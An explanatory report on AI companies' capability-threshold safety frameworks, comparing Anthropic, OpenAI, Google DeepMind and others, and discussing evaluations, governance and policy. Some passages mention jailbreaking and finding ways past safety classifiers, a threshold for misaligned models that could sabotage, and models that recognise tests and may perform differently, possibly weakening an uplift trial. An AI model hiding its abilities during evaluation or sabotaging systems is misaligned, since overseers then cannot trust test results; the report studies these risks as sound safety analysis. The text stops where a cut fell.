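# How AI companies' capability-threshold frameworks have shaped government policy and model releases

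## What is a capability-threshold framework?

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable AI models for severe risks and deciding how to respond to the results. Most of these frameworks are based on capability thresholds. Each threshold describes an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and the company commits to taking stated precautions once a model has that ability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies had published their own by December 2025, and governments in Europe and the United States have begun to require such documents by law.

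These frameworks cover extreme risks. The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) covered only "catastrophic risks", meaning devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The company left misinformation, bias and privacy to other programmes. Later frameworks mostly cover the same few risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists the most common as help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could advance capabilities faster than safeguards can follow.

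### One commitment from start to finish

The central part of a framework is the if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place before doing Z". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, analyzes a hypothetical commitment on chemical and biological weapons in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Because the example is invented, it is simpler than any company's actual text, but it overlaps heavily with several of them.

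A capability-threshold framework starts with a threat, such as AI helping more people build biological weapons. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) observed that someone with enough training in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon today. Few people have that expertise, but an AI model that could act as an expert adviser, answering questions and diagnosing problems at each stage, would make it much more widely available.

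The next part is the tripwire, Karnofsky's term for the ability that would make the threat real. A model reaches this tripwire when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A model that can only recite textbook facts is well short of it.

The most direct way to test whether a model helps untrained people make and release a weapon would be to give some of them the model and others only search engines and textbooks, then compare how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run that test, so evaluators use less realistic substitutes. Volunteers can attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but involve a harmless organism. A human expert can play the part of a future model over chat, which shows where advice matters most. The easiest tests to run, and the most common in 2024, are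 simple ones such as sets of biology and chemistry questions. These are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to be much of an adviser. Passing them shows only that the slower and harder tests are worth running.

Any of these tests can underestimate a model if the testers prompt it badly or give it no tools, so they have to try to draw out its best performance. Tests can also overestimate a model whose training data included the answers. A company can leave itself a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that a model is near the threshold.

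Somebody then has to judge the result. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the process at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Staff write one report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and another on whether the safeguards work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. Every step happens inside the company, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no established mechanism, as of February 2026, for validating such decisions before release.

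The "then" half of Karnofsky's example sets two requirements, because people could get around a model's refusals in two ways. Users could persuade the model to answer anyway, which is called jailbreaking, so the company may release it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. Thieves could also copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and remove the refusals, so the company must store the weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them.

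If both protections hold, the release goes ahead. If the company cannot provide them, it should not release the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development as the model approaches the tripwire. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, describes two thresholds in sequence. The first concerns what the model can do, and the second concerns whether the model with its safeguards is safe enough to release. Crossing the first does not by itself prohibit anything. If the safeguards are ready in time, a framework can therefore work as intended without changing any release dates, which makes its influence hard to see from outside.

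The conditional form also made it easier for people who disagreed about the risk to support the same commitment. Those who expected dangerous models soon could expect safeguards soon, while those who thought the danger remote were agreeing to little more than testing. Karnofsky and METR both recommended the conditional form for this reason.

### Capabilities, compute and risk

The word "threshold" has three different meanings in this field, and companies have not kept them distinct. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that OpenAI called the capability levels in its first framework "risk thresholds". The paper sorts thresholds by what they measure and which decisions they are suited to.

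| Kind of threshold | What it measures | Example | What it is fit for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Arithmetic operations used to train a model | The EU AI Act's line at 10²⁵ floating-point operations | A first filter for models that deserve scrutiny |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do | Giving a novice working advice on a biological weapon | A trigger for safeguards |
| Risk threshold | Likelihood and severity of harm | In US aviation, at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing | Saying how much harm is acceptable, if anyone can estimate it reliably |

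Risk thresholds are the most principled of these because they limit the risk itself, which is what people care about. Aviation regulators can use them because they have long records of how aircraft fail, but AI developers have no such records, and the failures they fear most have never happened. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds, from February 2025, gives this as the main obstacle. A company could promise that its model will not raise the chance of a terrorist acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01%, but nobody could say with any confidence whether it had kept the promise. The company would also have a strong incentive to produce a low estimate.

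Testers can examine a model's capabilities before anyone outside the company has used it, and so before it causes any harm. Early testing matters because of how AI improves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023, that the general trend of progress is predictable but the arrival of any particular skill is not, so any new model might have a dangerous one (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He therefore proposed frequent tests for specific skills.

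Capability thresholds are convenient, but how much harm a capable model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting thresholds in 2024 mostly considered whether a capability could lead to disaster, and seldom how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict. It can also mean that the cyber and biological thresholds correspond to very different levels of risk without anyone having chosen the difference. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

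Unlike companies, lawmakers must decide whom a rule covers, and they often do so by the amount of compute used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the reasons: a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, the calculation costs little, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and the rule spares small firms because compute is expensive. By the paper's figures, an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A thousand of them would need roughly a year to reach the EU's threshold. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold ten times higher.

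Compute is a much less reliable indicator of danger. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, and refinements after the main training run can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute only to choose which models get a closer look. Their case has probably weakened a little since 2024, because capability gains now come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training, as Bengio and colleagues report. Nobody has proposed a substitute that is as easy to measure before a model exists.

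European rules combine compute and capability thresholds. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold falls under the AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models, and the accompanying Code of Practice then calls for the company to define its own risk tiers by model capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that both kinds of threshold concern what a developer must do as models grow more capable, but leave largely open which customers may use the dangerous capabilities.

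### Where the frameworks came from

The idea took shape at ARC Evals, a team that tested language models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 the team was part of a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and was preparing to become an independent organisation, now called METR. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and thanked the team for its advice. A week later, ARC Evals published the general case for such policies. It argued that a good policy should state which test results would make it unsafe to continue, which protections are necessary, how the developer will catch early warnings, whether the developer is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can verify any of this.

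Anthropic's version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered systems such as chess programs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, for systems that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are not reliable enough to add much real danger. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show early signs of being able to replicate themselves. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model. It also committed to pausing training or delaying a release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities.

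Both organisations had already considered competitors. METR suggested that a developer might in some circumstances continue development without adequate protection if other companies' progress was itself unacceptably dangerous, it had exhausted every alternative, and it told its staff, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic rejected a milder argument, that a model adds less danger if rival language models already make the same harm possible, because it feared a race to the bottom.

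OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came next, on 18 December. It graded models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The company would release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or below. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024 with *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which described "Critical Capability Levels" and early-warning tests meant to trigger before a model reached one. This promise was looser than the other two because, as Karnofsky noted, Google left itself to choose, case by case, which safeguards went with which level.

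In the same month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The frameworks vary. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Companies also keep revising them, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's alone. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's report card on AI companies, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), found that five of the largest developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds or clear rules about who decides.

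### What the first policy was meant to achieve

Anthropic (2026) introduced a rewritten policy in February 2026 and described its hopes for the original. Within the company, the policy was meant to be a "forcing function" that would get staff to build safeguards faster by making them requirements for training and launching models. Anthropic hoped that announcing the policy would encourage rivals to adopt similar ones in a "race to the top", and that those policies might then become industry standards or inform AI laws. It also hoped that reaching a threshold would provide evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act as well, since some of the strongest safeguards would be impossible for one company to implement alone.

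Documents from 2023 support the account of its motives that Anthropic gave two and a half years later. Amodei told the summit that missing a safety deadline should directly affect Anthropic's ability to train models and ship products. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's interest in the idea, that it wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy and had published its own for that reason. Amodei also said the policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

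Governments have since gained some ways to check what companies tell them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models and their safeguards. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The US federal testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Department of Commerce.

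Each of Anthropic's hopes could come true or fail independently of the others. A policy binds a company only if it makes the company give up something it would otherwise have kept, such as a launch date or a group of customers. Rivals may publish similar documents because governments requested them at a summit or required them by law, rather than because the companies are competing on safety. A legislature can copy a framework's format but still let each company choose its own thresholds.

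## What do the frameworks commit companies to do?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set out precautions for models with dangerous abilities, but they differ on which abilities count and what happens if the precautions are not ready. OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches its upper capability level until it has specified suitable safeguards. Google DeepMind holds back general release until a governance body accepts the case that the model is safe. Anthropic promises to delay only under certain competitive conditions, because it no longer thinks one company can keep overall risk low by itself.

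Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called it "the foundation" of its approach to severe risks in May 2026, when it issued a separate document about its legal duties. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework because its upcoming models needed a broader approach. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The main provisions compare as follows.

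| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and deploying weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automating attacks, or the discovery and use of flaws. Critical: doing so unaided against many well-defended systems | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm |
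| AI research | Replacing all the company's researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | High: a capable engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automated research | Replacing any Google team that works on improving AI, or substantially accelerating progress |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | A corporate governance body |
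| If safeguards are not ready | Delay only in stated competitive conditions | No release at High, no further development at Critical | No general release |

### Biological weapons and automated research

The companies agree most closely about weapons made by non-experts. Anthropic's lower threshold covers a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and deploy it. OpenAI's High level covers a model that gives a "novice", defined in much the same way, meaningful help in creating a known threat. But a model that could guide a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen, but not through spreading it, might reach High at OpenAI and stay below Anthropic's threshold.

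OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Advice therefore counts towards the threshold even if a rival's chatbot already gives it, and the threshold does not become harder to reach as capable AI spreads.

Both companies have a higher threshold for novel weapons. At OpenAI, a model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human help. Anthropic's threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, trying to build a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

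OpenAI and Anthropic plan very different responses to these similar thresholds. OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon.

Automated AI research is harder to define because every developer already uses AI in its research. Anthropic's threshold is crossed if a model can replace the company's entire research and research-engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible main cause. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress, an 81-fold gain, into one year.

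OpenAI sets its Critical threshold at either a superhuman research agent or a model that brings about a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. If AI tripled the speed of a company's progress, the company would probably cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Under an exclusion Anthropic added in July 2026, its threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

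The remaining categories overlap less. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. It now tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools made possible, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned AI, meaning systems that might pursue goals their developers did not intend. It applies when people rely heavily on such systems and give them access to sensitive assets, and the systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The threshold depends on both what a model can do and how people use it, so a company could cross it without training a new model.

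### Cyberattacks

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High cyber threshold if it can remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches Critical if it can find zero-days (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits of every severity level without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and execute new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a user gives it only a general goal.

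Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on both a model's capability and the harm it could cause. A model reaches the threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on likelihood and damage, so the company has to estimate how many attackers would use the model, what they would attack and how fast defenders would respond. This brings back the problem of estimating harm that has never happened.

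Anthropic's version 3.0, from February 2026, had no cyber threshold, and version 3.4 still has none.

A hypothetical model shows how the frameworks differ. Overnight, it can find unknown flaws in an up-to-date web browser, an operating system and the control software of a power station, and write programs that exploit them, but it knows little biology and could not replace a research team. OpenAI would almost certainly classify the model as Critical and would have to apply safeguards during development, even if it never planned a release. At Google DeepMind, the same test results would not be enough to decide whether the model had reached the threshold. Staff might conclude that it makes severe attacks much more likely. But if they concluded that few attackers could turn the exploits into large-scale damage before defenders fixed the flaws, the model would stay below the threshold. At Anthropic,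 the model's hacking ability would trigger nothing in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The misalignment threshold might apply if Anthropic gave the model wide access to the company's systems, depending on the access and the model's capacity for sabotage.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in an upcoming model, Astra. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra prepared a web page that, when opened, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

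Anthropic does restrict cyber abilities, but through programmes outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, while security professionals who pass vetting can apply for one of three levels of wider access. At the end of November the company delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anyone who read only the Responsible Scaling Policy would underestimate how much cyber risk affects what Anthropic sells and to whom. But the company could loosen these restrictions without changing any threshold in the policy.

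### What crossing a threshold requires

Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches its High level for biology or cyber externally, it must have safeguards against misuse. It can argue that users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, that monitoring would catch them before they did unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. At least one of these arguments must cover each plausible known route to severe harm. OpenAI lists measures that could support them, including training the model to refuse harmful requests, detecting such requests automatically and checking users' identities, but calls the list illustrative. Its security practices for High models are firmer but still broad. They include encryption, strict limits on staff access, round-the-clock incident response and independent audits.

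Before large-scale internal use of a model at the High level for cyber, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. In the table of thresholds, the High row for AI self-improvement requires only security controls.

Anthropic ties its lower chemical and biological threshold to its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and measures against theft of the model's weights. The company commits to keeping these protections or replacing them with something at least as strong. This is probably the most concrete promise in the current policy, because anyone can compare new safeguards with those already in place.

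For more advanced abilities, Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If AI could automate research, for example, the company would keep and analyse comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work, examine its models for dangerous tendencies and pursue ambitious security projects. It recommends that the industry go further, and that every developer be able to argue strongly that using or stealing its models would not make anyone, including teams backed by the most powerful states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security at about level 4 of the five-level scale devised by RAND, a research organisation, which is meant to withstand most operations by the world's most capable hacking agencies. Anthropic explicitly declines to promise to meet this standard alone.

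Anthropic publishes dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, though it calls them public goals and not hard commitments. One was to build an internal system that matched all the outside participants in its reward programme combined at finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, ahead of a target of 1 January 2027. Such a goal can pressure staff to deliver a safeguard, but missing it would not oblige Anthropic to hold back a model.

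Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, arguing that the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, supports its argument about misalignment with eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. This format gives outsiders much more reasoning to criticise than a list of controls would, but it makes it less clear in advance what would count as failure.

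Google DeepMind relies on a similar argument, called a safety case. When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, general release has to wait until the appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate.

### Who can say no

Insiders make the final decision at all three companies. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. They may make decisions without the group's participation and may accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them.

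Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report and any plans that depend on it. They then share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report. Outside review is required only if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the company has redacted so much of the report that the public could not properly judge its conclusions. The Trust can request a review in other cases.

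OpenAI's rule for Critical models gives these decision-makers their clearest instruction, which is to halt development until the company has specified the necessary safeguards and security controls. A separate provision requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so specifying them alone does not satisfy the framework. But OpenAI both writes the standard and judges whether it has met it. The 2025 framework did not specify the Critical standard, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it described the necessary protections in the same announcement and judged them sufficient for release.

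Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its competitors' progress and safety measures. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This first promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

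Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to prepare for, but does not promise to stop because, if it stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company says it would still strongly consider pausing, which is much weaker than the commitment to pause in its first policy.

### Rivals, revisions and loose wording

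Marginal-risk clauses let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor has released a comparable model without them. The argument is that strict filters on one model achieve little if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. For example, if a rival releases a model with High biological ability and weak filters, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for biology, but only after rigorously confirming this and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

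These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but the least careful company can still lower the standard for everyone else. If ten unprotected models are available, removing any one changes little, so each developer can truthfully claim that its own model adds almost no risk, even though the ten together may add a great deal.

OpenAI also considers competitors at an earlier stage, when its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a launch. The group considers the risk already posed by other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. This comparison can affect a decision without the announcement that the marginal-risk clause requires.

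Anthropic also allows marginal-risk arguments, but does not promise to stay ahead of the rival in question. Instead, it must disclose how its models and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Google DeepMind warns more broadly that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

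Companies can also change the rules themselves. Some flexibility is sensible in a field that changes this fast, but it means that a company's promises bind it only until it amends them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, changing the definition of automated research twice and the threshold for novel weapons once. It described the changes of 2 April as clarifications prompted by readers. At OpenAI, amendments go through the Safety Advisory Group to the company's leaders, as launch decisions do.

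Companies' least visible discretion comes from undefined terms in the frameworks. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk, Google DeepMind's safety case must be "adequate", and Anthropic recommends a "strong argument". None of these phrases is tied to a minimum test result. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and OpenAI has other layers of protection besides the model's refusals. But the framework sets no minimum refusal rate for release, so the figure cannot show whether OpenAI met its own standard.

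*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, similarly objects that the safeguards sections generally set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi writes that the fundamental design principle of Anthropic's rewritten policy is flexibility. A defender could reply that a fixed number would soon become obsolete and that companies would train their models to pass it. Anthropic makes a related case, having found lists of specific controls for future models too rigid. This is a good reason to avoid fixing every test years in advance, but a weaker reason for a company to be the only judge of its own argument.

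### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Meta's February 2025 framework builds the comparison with existing tools into the threshold. Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to bring one about. If it would, and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough, Meta stops development. If a model would help significantly without making the whole scenario possible, Meta does not release it until it has reduced the risk. Because the rule for stopping development requires unique help, a dangerous model might not trigger it if a competitor's model already offers the same help.

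In the same month, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks closer to OpenAI's. Both cover weapons of mass destruction and offensive cyber operations. Microsoft adds advanced autonomy, and Amazon adds automated AI research. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Amazon commits to not deploying a model that exceeds its thresholds without appropriate safeguards.

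xAI took a different approach in its framework of August 2025 by setting numerical criteria for how its systems behave. One requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, for example about biological weapons. Another requires it to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. These rules are easier to check than "adequate" safeguards, but a precise limit can still be a lenient one. A model that lies 45% of the time would pass the second test.

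### What comparisons of the documents show

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies element by element. It finds, for example, that eight of the twelve include conditions for halting development. Such counts show how widely the basic format has spread but not how demanding the conditions are, since a promise to pause over any risk the company considers unmanageable counts as much as a promise with a specific trigger.

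SaferAI, a French nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, also scored the quality of twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). It used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%.

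SaferAI found that almost no company set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, specified the capability at which it would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. It also found that vague wording makes it hard to predict what a company would do in a given situation. Its finding about pauses probably differs from METR's count of eight because METR recorded whether a policy contained conditions for stopping, while SaferAI graded how well the company had defined them.

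The percentages depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria and weights, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company has dealt with 35% of the risk. Anthropic has also replaced the policy that SaferAI scored. More fundamentally, both comparisons assess documents rather than what companies do. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or take precautions that its framework never required. For example, Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 would not count towards a score based only on its policy's text, which contains no cyber threshold.

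Checking whether a company followed its framework requires internal evidence, such as test results, dates and approval records. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The review can establish whether the right people received and signed a report, but it does not cover whether they made the right decision.

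## How can anyone tell whether a threshold has been crossed?

A capability threshold concerns what a model would enable in the real world, but a test measures only how the model performs in a quiz, a trial with volunteers or a simulated network. Someone has to judge how well the test result reflects the model's real-world ability. In cybersecurity, some tests now resemble the real activity closely enough that an outsider could repeat them and reach a similar conclusion. Biology has no such test, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have added safeguards to models because they could not show that the models fell short of a threshold.

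### Proxy tests and uplift trials

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) judges the available tests by three criteria: whether scores still have room to rise, whether other groups have confirmed the results, and whether the task resembles the harm in question. Few tests meet all three. Frontier models already solve about 93% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so a high score on it is little help in identifying dangerous models.

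The paper's preferred cyber test is TLO, a simulated corporate network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, averaged fewer than two steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026 but never completed the attack in ten attempts. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it twice in ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it six times. These figures are not success rates for real criminals, who face different targets, but they do show that a model can carry out a whole intrusion, which tests made of separate puzzles can't show.

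Anterola and colleagues propose that any model able to complete TLO should trigger stronger safeguards, whichever company made it. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the rule, they would apply it to the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate. Two successes in ten attempts, for example, are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%. But the lower end of this kind of interval is above zero after even one success, so a single lucky run would still trigger the rule.

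The biological tests measure the threat less directly. On VCT, which tests the practical know-how that virologists pick up in the laboratory, the best models score about 52%, against about 22% for human experts. That is impressive, but a model that can answer questions about laboratory work may not be able to help someone else do it successfully.

Uplift trials come closer to showing whether a threshold has been crossed, because they compare people working with and without the model's help. Anthropic's trials score the protocols that participants produce. The group helped by Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as the group without it, and for Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2 in advance as the level of concern. It later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors.

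Both the rise and the fall in those numbers could be noise, because the trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals. Nobody outside the company can repeat the trials. An earlier trial by RAND, which gave its comparison group only the internet, found no statistically significant difference in how viable the two groups' attack plans were. That result applies to the models of the time, which were much weaker.

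### Drawing out a model's full ability

Evaluators call getting a model's best performance "elicitation". It requires good prompts, tools and a harness, the software that lets the model act over many steps. It also costs money, because models do better when they can work for longer. On TLO, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains did not appear to be levelling off. A model that fails every attempt at 100 million tokens might therefore succeed with more. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a threshold has to specify the budget and the harness. Otherwise a company could stay below it by spending little on its tests, without falsifying anything.

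Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. This could explain Opus 4.6's weaker performance in the uplift trial, though no one can tell from the scores. More computing power would not solve this problem, which makes reassuring results harder to trust just as models become capable enough for those results to matter.

### When a company cannot rule a capability out

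A company can handle ambiguous test results in two ways. It can wait to apply safeguards until tests show that a model has the dangerous ability, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the safeguards. Or it can apply them unless tests show that the ability is absent, which puts the burden on whoever wants to release the model without them. An ambiguous result therefore leads to a release without the safeguards under the first approach and with them under the second.

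Both Anthropic and OpenAI have used the second approach for their lower biological thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its threshold, as a precaution. Later that year, OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High threshold, but treated the model as High anyway. The companies probably changed their approach because models began to pass the simple tests, leaving only slow and ambiguous ones.

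In cybersecurity, test results confirmed OpenAI's precautionary warning about Astra within a month. Biology has no test comparable to breaking into a browser, so a precautionary classification there can last indefinitely.

Companies have not applied the standard evenly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that Anthropic found it "less clear" that it could rule out the upper biological threshold for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, yet did not treat either model as having crossed it. Anthropic stated that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold either, but admitted that the wording, taken "at face value", already fitted Opus 4.7 and many other models, which do give significant help to people working on novel weapons. Anthropic said this very literal reading missed the risks the policy was about, and it later changed the wording.

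Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but it had written the threshold, run the tests and then decided that the threshold did not mean what it appeared to mean. Anthropic's Risk Reports and Google DeepMind's safety cases have a similar weakness. They rightly put the burden of proof on the developer, but the developer also decides whether it has met that burden.

### Turning a cyber capability into expected harm

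Anterola and colleagues also try to put the companies' differently worded cyber thresholds on a common scale, the expected harm in a year. For each type of attack they calculate:

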